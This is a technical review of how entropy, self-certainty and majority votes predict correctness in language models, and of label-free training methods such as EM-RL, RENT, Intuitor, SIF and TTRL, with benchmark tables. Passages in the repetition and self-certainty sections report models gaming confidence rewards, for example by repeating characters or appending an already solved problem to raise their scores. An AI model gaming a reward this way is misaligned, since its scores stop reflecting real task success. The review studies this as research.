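Sharma and Chopra found lower token entropy in correct responses than in incorrect ones for three reasoning models on each of three benchmarks. For Qwen3-30B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, entropy averaged 0.24 bits in correct responses and 0.45 bits in incorrect ones. Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, found the same pattern for three image-and-text models on each of three datasets. When they averaged entropy over the answer tokens alone, the result depended on the model and dataset and sometimes reversed.

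Surprisingly, entropy over the whole response can predict correctness better than entropy over the answer alone. Bahuguna found that in chains averaging 602 tokens, removing the answer token barely changed the mean entropy, and concluded that the mean mostly measures fluency. Using this mean to decide when to vote did not improve accuracy. Entropy over long responses may have worked better in other studies because it partly reflects how hard the question is. Althoubi found that response length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 on MATH-500, because models write more on harder problems. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, but this fell to 0.47, below chance, once Althoubi removed the effect of length.

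Log-probability is harder to interpret. Althoubi fitted a weighted combination of six signals to predict correctness. For Qwen3-8B, the log-probability of the answer had a positive weight with reasoning off and a negative one with reasoning on, although the model's parameters were the same. These weights show only what log-probability adds to the other five signals, and for Qwen3-32B the weight was negative in both modes. Still, a high answer probability after a long chain of reasoning may reflect how firmly the reasoning has committed the model to an answer, whether or not that answer is right.

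Stated confidence is generally the weakest signal in small models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B trivia questions and had it give a confidence percentage for each answer. The model reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but answered 57.2% correctly. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the first answer token. Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions found rank correlations of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to separate them.

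### What post-training changes

Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's initial training to predict text, tends to make models more certain. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of the text a model generates with its log loss on human text, a penalty for giving low probability to what people wrote. The two should match in a calibrated model. In base models, the entropy was too high and grew with the length of the text. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy. The paper measures calibration against human writing, so it does not show whether more certain answers are more often correct.

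Sharma and Chopra argue that advanced post-training creates the link between entropy and correctness. They cite Llama 3.3 70B, which by their account had only standard instruction tuning, and whose entropy on GPQA was almost the same for correct answers (0.242 bits) as for incorrect ones (0.255 bits). This is weak evidence because it comes from a single comparison model, which also differs from the others in training data and size. Ding suggests that post-training may have had the opposite effect on GPT-4.1, concentrating its answers faster than it made them accurate, but does not test this.

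A cleaner test measures the same model before and after training, as Cacioli did on a small scale by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The planned version used only questions whose most frequent answer was right, so nearly all the targets were 95%, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli added questions whose most frequent answer was wrong, which had low targets, the AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell by more than 7 points in both versions. Training can improve a confidence signal while making the answers worse, and the improvement here depended on an answer key, which was needed to compute the targets.

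### Restarting answers from confident and uncertain points

These figures are all for finished answers. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether low entropy in the middle of an answer predicts how it ends. For each of two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, they chose 20 competition problems that the model had solved in 6 to 14 of 32 attempts. They then randomly picked two correct and two incorrect responses from the attempts at each problem.

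In each response, excluding the first and last fifth, they looked for two stretches of 32 tokens at similar positions, one with high average entropy and one with low, with the largest possible difference between them. For each stretch, they kept only the text before it, had the model continue from there 64 times, and checked the final answers. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model | Original response | Restart at low entropy | Restart at high entropy |
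|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Correct | 57.8 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Incorrect | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Correct | 62.5 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Incorrect | 3.2 | 15.9 |

Restarting a response from a low-entropy point usually led to the same outcome as the original. Two continuations from such a point had about the first 29 tokens in common on average, compared with 4 to 7 tokens from a high-entropy point. When the original response was incorrect, at least 93% of restarts from low-entropy points also failed, while about one in six restarts from high-entropy points succeeded.

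So low entropy in these responses accompanied commitment to a path, whether right or wrong. Part of the effect may come from mistakes made before the restart point, which the continuations inherit. The study also covered only 20 problems per model, all of medium difficulty. Yeo and colleagues used the result to design a training method that reinforces uncertain steps in correct answers and penalises confident steps in incorrect ones. With this method, the 4B model averaged 31.0% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.5% with ordinary GRPO, but the method requires a gold reward.

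### Errors that look like knowledge

Confidence probably fails to predict correctness when something pushes a model towards one particular wrong answer, such as a widely held misconception. If most writers in the training text repeat a false claim, the model will tend to give that claim a high probability, and its samples will agree on it.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called a model's error self-consistent if its single most likely response was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as that response. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause, but did not test this.

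Entropy over the meanings of sampled answers distinguished inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54, because by definition the sampled answers agree. P(True) does not depend on agreement, but its AUROC also dropped for these errors, to between 0.53 and 0.75. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations did better, at 0.75 to 0.86 when tested on the same kind of questions. The activations therefore contain some information about self-consistent errors, though the classifier needed labelled examples to extract it.

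If models made different errors, a second model could catch the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But Ding found that among 15 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, the two chose the same wrong option on 10 (67%), compared with the 31% expected from how often each model picks each letter. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 such questions, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, though the Opus result could be chance.

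These results are compatible because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong options to choose from, while Tan and colleagues used open-ended questions and included those that the larger Llama answered correctly. A second model therefore removes many errors, but when it is also wrong, its agreement is weak evidence. Ding acknowledges that some of the shared errors may come from flaws in the benchmark.

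The remaining case is a question for which the model has learned one plausible but wrong method. Suppose a car drives out at 30 miles per hour and returns over the same road at 60. Its average speed is 40, but a model that averages the two speeds will answer 45 every time, and every step it writes will be fluent and have high probability under the model.

Althoubi's main experiment measures how often errors coincide in this way, though not whether the same method causes them. It uses Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning from the same parameters. The collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to a question, picked at random, are identical:

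C = Σ n_a (n_a − 1) / (n (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a the number that gave wrong answer a. If four of six wrong samples give 45 and the other two each give a different answer, C is 12/30, or 0.4. Turning reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which could distort the comparison by leaving wrong answers only on the hardest questions. When Althoubi restricted the comparison to questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, C still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

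With reasoning, the model's wrong answers matched one another more often, but this is less of a problem than it sounds because there were fewer of them. Reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%.

### Ranking questions and choosing between answers

Most of the AUROC figures above pool answers to many questions, and a signal can score well this way without helping to choose between two answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, and answers a hard question ten times and gets it right twice. Its confidence is 0.9 for every answer to the easy question and 0.5 for every answer to the hard one. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.85, but within each question it is 0.5, because the right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

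Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect samples from Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA using the margin at the answer token, which is the log-probability of the letter the model wrote minus that of the most probable other letter. Across all questions, the share of samples with a margin above 10 nats was 5.9 percentage points higher among correct samples than among incorrect ones (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Within the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval that included zero (−5.0 to 2.2). Even samples that disagreed with the most frequent answer had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, which makes the chosen letter hundreds of millions of times as probable as the next, so the chain of reasoning had in effect fixed the answer before the model wrote the letter. These measurements cover only one model because Bahuguna could not evaluate the planned replication.

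Althoubi tested whether confidence helps choose among sampled answers to the same question, using it to weight each answer's vote. None of the 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models and five benchmarks improved significantly on a plain majority vote. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain one in 98.5% of cases, and was right in 56.3% of the rest. The experiment used only eight samples per question and did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples.

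GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same question, so differences in confidence between easy and hard questions don't affect training. In the example above, every advantage would be zero despite the pooled AUROC of 0.85. A confidence reward can directly improve accuracy only to the extent that right answers score higher than wrong answers to the same question.

Confidence can help select a right answer only when a model's samples include both right and wrong ones. Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions. All ten were right on 963 questions, none was right on 729, and only the other 308 had a mix. On the 729, a reward based on the gold answers would give every sample the same score and leave the model unchanged, but a confidence reward could still favour one wrong answer over another.

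## Entropy minimization and confidence rewards in language models

In May 2025, three research groups reported that language models got better at mathematics when training rewarded only their confidence. Agarwal and colleagues' method was the closest to Tent because its only objective was Shannon entropy. Unlike Tent, it used different questions for training and testing.

### Three ways to lower the entropy

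EM-FT (entropy minimization by fine-tuning) replaces ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model writes one answer to each question. EM-FT then sums the entropy of the next-token probabilities over every position in that answer and updates the parameters by gradient descent to reduce the sum.

EM-RL uses reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. The model writes four answers to each question, and training makes the lower-entropy ones more probable. EM-RL-token adds up the next-token entropies, as EM-FT does, while EM-RL-sequence uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Unlike EM-FT, which sharpens the next-token probabilities within an answer, EM-RL compares finished answers and changes how often the model writes each kind.

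EM-INF leaves the parameters alone and works while the model is writing. Before each token, the program takes the model's logits (its raw scores for every token in the vocabulary) and treats them as if they were parameters. It adjusts them in 5 to 15 small steps that lower the entropy, down to a floor between 0.1 and 0.5, and then samples the token. Because the logits can move freely, each step changes a token's score in proportion to

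p (log p + H)

With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the scores change by +0.31, −0.16 and −0.15, multiplied by the step size. The most probable token's score always rises. The second token's score falls slightly more than the third's, so the two could swap places if they were nearly tied. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make sampling less random, never changes the order. Without the floor, EM-INF would end up always choosing the most probable token (greedy decoding).

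### Entropy training compared with label training

Agarwal and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 math questions and Eurus-2-7B-SFT, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, on 25,000 programming problems. They also trained the same models on the same questions with labels, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is closely related to GRPO and compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

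| Training | Labels | Mathematics (five benchmarks) | Programming (two benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |

EM-RL-token came within a point of the best label-trained model on both subjects. EM-FT did nearly as well on mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation.

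These results are weaker evidence that labels can be replaced than they seem. The developer's own instruction-tuned version of the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, averaged 44.2% on the same five mathematics benchmarks without any of this training. The successful methods, with or without labels, all scored slightly below that. They probably brought out much the same ability, which the base model already had but rarely showed. The reinforcement learning runs may also not have been entirely label-free, because Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop them, and such sets usually have labels.

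EM-FT lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench, one of the programming benchmarks, from 18.4% to 17.2%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the problems regularly added to the benchmark differ from the model's original training data, which would make this a counterpart of a natural shift in vision. But EM-RL-token raised accuracy on the same benchmark to 24.5%, so a shift in the data can't fully explain the drop.

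The gains nearly disappeared when training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its average on the five mathematics benchmarks was 19.6% before training and between 19.9% and 20.5% after the three kinds of entropy training, while RLOO with labels raised it to 25.6%. Agarwal and colleagues think the Llama model lacked some of the reasoning habits that Qwen models have, which made its confidence unreliable. Entropy training also had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a test of predicting a person's values from their earlier statements, where accuracy was 65.9% before training and at most 66.3% after it.

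EM-INF raised the average mathematics scores of three instruction-tuned models by 1.5 to 2.2 points. The 8B Llama rose from 19.6% to 21.7%, a larger gain than it got from training. A simpler method that lowers the temperature until the entropy reaches a target did better for two of the three models. On SciCode, a set of difficult scientific programming problems, EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 4.6% to 10.7%, ahead of GPT-4o's 9.2%. The scores on this test are all multiples of about 1.5 points, which suggests that the gain was about four problems.

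### Confidence rewards on the test questions

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the version closest to test-time adaptation in the strict sense. Its method, RENT, trains on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers, except on GSM8K, which has separate training and test questions. RENT uses GRPO with five answers per question and rewards each answer with the negative of its average token entropy. Agarwal's reward sums the token entropies instead, and this difference affects how training fails.

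Before training, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured how well entropy over nine different selections of a response's tokens correlated with accuracy on three datasets. Entropy over the last stretch of the response correlated much better than entropy over the first stretch. Entropy over the final answer's tokens alone correlated poorly, although the researchers describe those tokens as the most informative in their introduction. The poor correlation matches Bahuguna's finding that a model has usually settled on its answer before writing it. These correlations may partly reflect differences between easy and hard questions, which GRPO ignores.

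To test whether the gains came only from better formatting, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained each model with a control reward that checked only whether the answer followed the required format. The table gives average accuracy in percent over GSM8K, MATH500, AMC, AIME and GPQA.

| Model | Before training | Format reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.2 | 17.0 | 20.6 |
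| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 40.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 36.3 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2 | 52.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 53.1 | 57.7 | 60.1 |

The format reward alone produced between a third and two thirds of the gain, depending on the model. This resembles the results with corrupted images, where re-estimating the normalization statistics accounted for at least half of Tent's improvement, before any entropy minimization. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to better reasoning, but it could also come from steadier sampling. They sampled the test answers at a temperature of 0.8, where a model with lower entropy makes fewer random errors. Testing with greedy decoding would separate the two explanations.

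The evidence for transfer to new questions is weak. On GSM8K, five of the six models gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points, though most had little room to improve. The sixth, Mistral, rose from 38.1% to 49.2%. One of the largest gains, from 11.0% to 27.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, came on AIME, which has only 30 questions, all used in training. The AIME gain also explains why RENT beat a majority-vote reward for this model (57.7% to 55.9%), since the two had the same average on the other four benchmarks. Random rewards reached 52.8%, the same as the format reward.

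In the table from Prabhudesai and colleagues, the two Qwen2.5-Math models start at 85.2% and 95.6% on GSM8K, and their gains from entropy minimization are similar to those of the other models. This doesn't support the paper's remark that the Math models gained a lot because they often struggled to follow instructions and so began at or near zero. If a model did start near zero for that reason, the gain would be much like repairing a corruption, because the model already had the mathematical ability and something unrelated to mathematics was hiding it. Testing this idea requires models that did start near zero.

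### Self-certainty as a reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, provide such a test. Their method, Intuitor, also uses GRPO without labels but replaces entropy with self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform:

SC = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ p_t), where KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σ log(V p_j)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, p_t is the next-token probabilities at position t, U is the uniform distribution, V is the vocabulary size, and p_j is the probability of token j. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Equal probabilities give a self-certainty of zero. With three options, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.32, and 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 give 0.99.

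Entropy weights each token's contribution by its probability, so very improbable tokens hardly affect it, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally. If the probabilities change from 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, entropy falls only from 0.39 to 0.33, but self-certainty rises from 0.99 to 2.77. Self-certainty therefore depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. It also has no upper limit, whereas entropy can't go below zero.

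Zhao and colleagues trained, usually in a single pass, on the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. They tested with greedy decoding, so less random sampling cannot explain their gains. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training.

| Starting model | Instruction-tuned | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | MATH500 with gold reward |
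|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 0.2 | 71.1 | 9.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 67.3 | 79.2 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 55.3 | 87.3 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 75.1 | 92.3 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Yes | 68.8 | 72.3 | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | Yes | 69.1 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 |

On GSM8K, the four base models gained 12 to 71 points and the two instruction-tuned models gained 2 to 4. Room for improvement does not explain this difference, because the base model Qwen2.5-3B started at about the same accuracy as the two tuned models. The contrast is weaker on MATH500, where the base models other than the smallest gained 7 to 11 points and the tuned models gained 4 and 7. The comparison also mixes model families and does not include both the base and tuned versions of any model.

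### Repairing expression failures

The base models' results before training suggest that many of their errors were expression failures. Given a chat-style prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B produced repetitive nonsense, which accounts for its score of 0.2% on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, Zhao and colleagues used the benchmark's own prompt format, and the same untrained model scored 29.7%. Intuitor raised this to only 31.0%, and a gold reward to 31.5%. Training therefore helped far more on the test where the prompt format had caused the model to fail, although the two tests also cover different subjects.

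Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B would solve the given problem and then go on to an unrelated one. This probably explains why it scored lower than the 3B model on the school problems of GSM8K, since a grader that looks for the final answer could easily pick up the answer to the unrelated problem.

Training on mathematics also improved the models' programming, and part of the gain again came from how they expressed their answers. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B at first returned the prompt's placeholder line ("YOUR CODE HERE") instead of a program, and it still did so after 20 training steps. By step 30 it wrote a complete but wrong program, and by step 40 a correct one. On LiveCodeBench, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with Intuitor but fell to 8.5% with a gold reward. Zhao and colleagues show a case in which the gold-trained model returned the placeholder.

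As in the repair of a corruption, the model already had the ability, and training brought it out without labels. But a model that can't follow instructions doesn't always gain from this training. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the model's near-zero accuracy on MATH did not rise. They suggest that the model did not fit the chat format. Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't fit it well either, but presumably produced enough coherent answers for the reward to favour them. A confidence reward can only favour answers the model actually writes, so it can't bring out an ability that never appears in the samples.

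Experiments on instruction-tuned models differ in how much labels help. A gold reward beat Intuitor by only 1.8 and 0.2 points on MATH500 for the two tuned models, so there may have been little to learn from that dataset with or without labels. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels added 6 points and entropy added less than 1. Training could therefore fix some of that model's errors, but confidence did not identify the right answers well enough to fix them.

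### Why entropy rewards lead to repetition

A language model that has started to repeat itself can predict its next token almost perfectly, so repetitive text has very low entropy. Repetition is therefore an easy way to increase a reward for low average entropy. For example, if a model adds 800 tokens of repetition with an average entropy of 0.01 nats to a 200-token answer with an average entropy of 0.3, the overall average falls to 0.07. The reward rises even though the model has added nothing useful.

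A reward based on the sum doesn't have this flaw. In the example, the total entropy rises from 60 to 68 nats, so the repetition lowers the reward. But a sum favours short answers, because every extra token with any uncertainty also lowers the reward. Zhao and colleagues saw both effects with log-probability rewards. When they rewarded the total log-probability of an answer, Qwen2.5-3B wrote shorter and shorter answers and accuracy dropped sharply. Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewarded for the average instead, wrote longer and longer answers, and training became unstable.

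Agarwal and colleagues also used total log-probability as the reward in EM-RL-sequence, which raised mathematics accuracy by nearly 17 points. The difference may come from their early stopping, or from their larger model and lower learning rate. Neither group ran the other's setup, so the cause is unknown.

When rewarded for low average entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B began repeating a single character in response to every question after only a few updates. Zhao and colleagues expected this because the model already gave many repetitive answers before this training, and the reward favoured them. Qwen2.5-3B, which was less prone to repetition, held up longer. Over two passes through the training questions, entropy and self-certainty rewards led to about the same peak accuracy. Accuracy then stayed near the peak with self-certainty, but declined steadily with entropy while the answers grew longer.

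Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to self-certainty being a stronger confidence signal that favours long answers less. It can still be exploited, however. When they computed self-certainty with a fixed copy of the original model instead of the model in training, accuracy collapsed around the 100th update. The model had begun to append an extra, already solved problem to each answer, which raised its score. This did not happen during the run when the scores came from the current model. Using self-certainty directly as a loss, without reinforcement learning, also raised accuracy at first and then led to collapse. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell after a short climb even at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, and they had to reduce it to 1 × 10⁻⁶.

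### Selective internal feedback

More recent experiments found that self-certainty can fail in the same way, but later in training. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained three small models with Intuitor on MATH for 115 updates, about twice as many as Zhao's group used for models of similar size. In all three, accuracy rose and then fell. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on held-out questions reached 73.4% at step 30 and was zero at step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. The drop was much smaller in another of their comparisons, where Intuitor's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.7%.

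In one of their examples, a model trained with Intuitor became more certain while its answer went from right to wrong. The task was to find the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284 (proper divisors are those smaller than the number itself). The model answered correctly at step 20. At step 115 it worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 off the list of divisors, checked the incomplete list several times and gave a wrong answer. This answer was about a third longer than the earlier one and had higher average self-certainty (101.6 compared with 93.7), possibly because rechecking a list is repetitive and therefore easy to predict.

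To explain why accuracy rises before it falls, Lu and colleagues construct a simplified model with three kinds of answer. At the start, 80% of its answers are wrong and have low certainty, 19% are right and have medium certainty, and 1% are wrong and have the highest certainty. A reward for certainty first moves probability from the uncertain wrong answers to the right ones, whose share peaks at about 52%. Probability then moves to the highly certain wrong answers, and the share of right answers falls to zero while the reward continues to rise. The simplified model omits the penalty for moving away from the original parameters, which slows this process in practice, but it shows that an early gain in accuracy is a poor guide to later accuracy, even when the reward function stays the same.

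Their proposed remedy, selective internal feedback (SIF), rewards an answer only if it is more certain than its rivals across most of its tokens, and not just on average:

1. The program computes the self-certainty of every token in an answer and sorts the values from highest to lowest.
2. It takes the averages of ten windows of 100 values, spread evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom.
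3. It compares each pair of answers to the same question. An answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 otherwise.

When a question has eight answers, an answer has to beat at least six of the other seven, so at most two can succeed. The program ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips any question whose remaining answers all earn the same reward.

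The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on twelve mathematics and science benchmarks. For Intuitor and the gold reward, Lu and colleagues used the version of the model that scored highest on validation questions during training. For SIF they used the final version, so choosing it required no labels.

| Starting model | Before training | Intuitor, best version | SIF, final version | Gold reward, best version |
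|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF's average gain was again largest for the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 15 points, and smallest for the instruction-tuned Llama, at 1.5. The base model's average includes a gain of nearly 47 points on GSM8K, from 33.0% to 79.6%. Its instruction-tuned version started at 85.2% in the tests by Prabhudesai and colleagues, so most of the GSM8K gain probably recovered what instruction tuning would have provided.

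SIF also outscored the gold reward on two of the models, but this is weak evidence against using labels because the gold-reward runs made only one pass over 7,500 questions. SIF's gains were also uneven. On GSM8K, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 88.1% to 83.6%, whereas the gold reward left it at 88.2%. Ignoring short answers may be a poor rule for easy problems, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

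They tested whether simpler changes to Intuitor would prevent its losses. Discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers at random delayed the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B but did not prevent it, and final accuracy was 0%, 3.1% and 15.1%, respectively. Giving a reward of 1 to the two answers with the highest average self-certainty raised peak accuracy to 75.9%, but final accuracy was 6.1%. They ran each variant only once.

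In a separate experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained for 40 steps on the questions of five benchmarks. Intuitor raised average accuracy from 42.6% to 45.4% midway through training, but accuracy fell back to 42.7% by the end. SIF reached 47.7% midway and finished at 47.2%. Without the comparison across windows, the most elaborate part of the method, SIF still finished at 46.8%, so that step added only 0.4 percentage points.

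SIF's selection rule works without labels because the answers it keeps are correct slightly more often than answers overall. Early in training, 65.3% of the kept answers were correct, compared with 60.6% of all answers. By the end, this advantage had shrunk from 4.7 points to 2.2, and accuracy across all answers had fallen from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1%. SIF therefore mostly slows the decline rather than removing its cause, at least over runs of this length.

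Lu and colleagues also measured pass@1, the accuracy of a single sampled answer, and pass@8, the share of questions on which at least one of eight sampled answers is right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with SIF for 80 steps on the questions of each of seven benchmarks. On average, pass@1 rose by 13.2 points and pass@8 by 4.8. On MATH500, pass@1 rose from 50.0% to 69.3%, and pass@8 from 85.2% to 88.6%. Training thus mostly raised the success rate on questions that the model could already solve in some of its attempts.

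## Majority-vote rewards and why wrong votes can cost little

A confidence reward scores how sure a model is as it writes, whatever answer it reaches. A majority-vote reward depends only on the final answers and favours the most frequent one. In Althoubi's tests, agreement among samples separated right answers from wrong ones well on competition mathematics and poorly on graduate science questions, so a majority-vote reward should help with the mathematics and work poorly on the science. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this reward on both subjects in *TTRL*. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the benchmark questions without their answers, which is test-time adaptation in the strict sense.

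### How TTRL turns votes into rewards

Zuo and colleagues train on each benchmark separately. For every question, one round has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program picks 32 of the 64 responses for training, which saves computation. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
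4. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the parameters.

Training runs for 10 rounds on the 500 questions of MATH-500 and for 80 rounds on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The pseudo-labels come from a new vote among the current model's answers in each round, so they can change as the model changes.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving A five times, B twice and C once. The vote picks A, so the five A responses earn 1 and the other three earn 0. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of 0.625. The table compares these advantages with those under a gold reward, first if A is the right answer and then if B is.

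| Answer | Samples | Majority vote | Gold reward, A right | Gold reward, B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| B | 2 | −0.625 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| C | 1 | −0.625 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

If A is right, the vote gives the same update as the gold reward. If B is right, the vote makes A more probable and B less probable, which is the wrong change for both. C also becomes less probable, which is correct because C is wrong in both cases. A right answer in the minority always gets a negative advantage from a majority vote, however good the reasoning behind it.

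### Amplification in both directions

Voting exaggerates whatever lead an answer already has. In the earlier example with two possible answers and a vote of five samples, each right with probability p, the vote is right with probability

10 p³(1 − p)² + 5 p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This gives the 68% for p = 0.6 and the 32% for p = 0.4. Suppose each round of training moved each sample's chance of being correct all the way to the accuracy of the previous vote. A question that started at 60% would go to 68%, 81% and 95% over three rounds, and one that started at 40% would go to 32%, 19% and 5%. Real updates are much smaller, but on a question trained in isolation they would move the chance in the same direction until nearly every sample gave one answer (lock-in).

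If this were all that happened, TTRL would make the model more consistent without making it better at finding answers. Accuracy would end near 100% on questions where the initial majority was right and near zero where it was wrong. Average per-sample accuracy would rise only to the accuracy of the initial vote.

### What TTRL achieved

The table shows the percent accuracy of a single sampled answer before and after training. AMC is an easier mathematics competition than AIME, and GPQA contains the graduate science questions.

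| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
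| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500 the models gained between 7 and 40 points. On GPQA they gained at most 5, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4. This difference was expected from the agreement figures, though the models also started with less knowledge of the science. As with confidence rewards, the base models gained more than the tuned ones. Two models already trained extensively in reasoning still gained 8 and 10 points on AIME 2024, but that is only two or three more correct answers out of 30.

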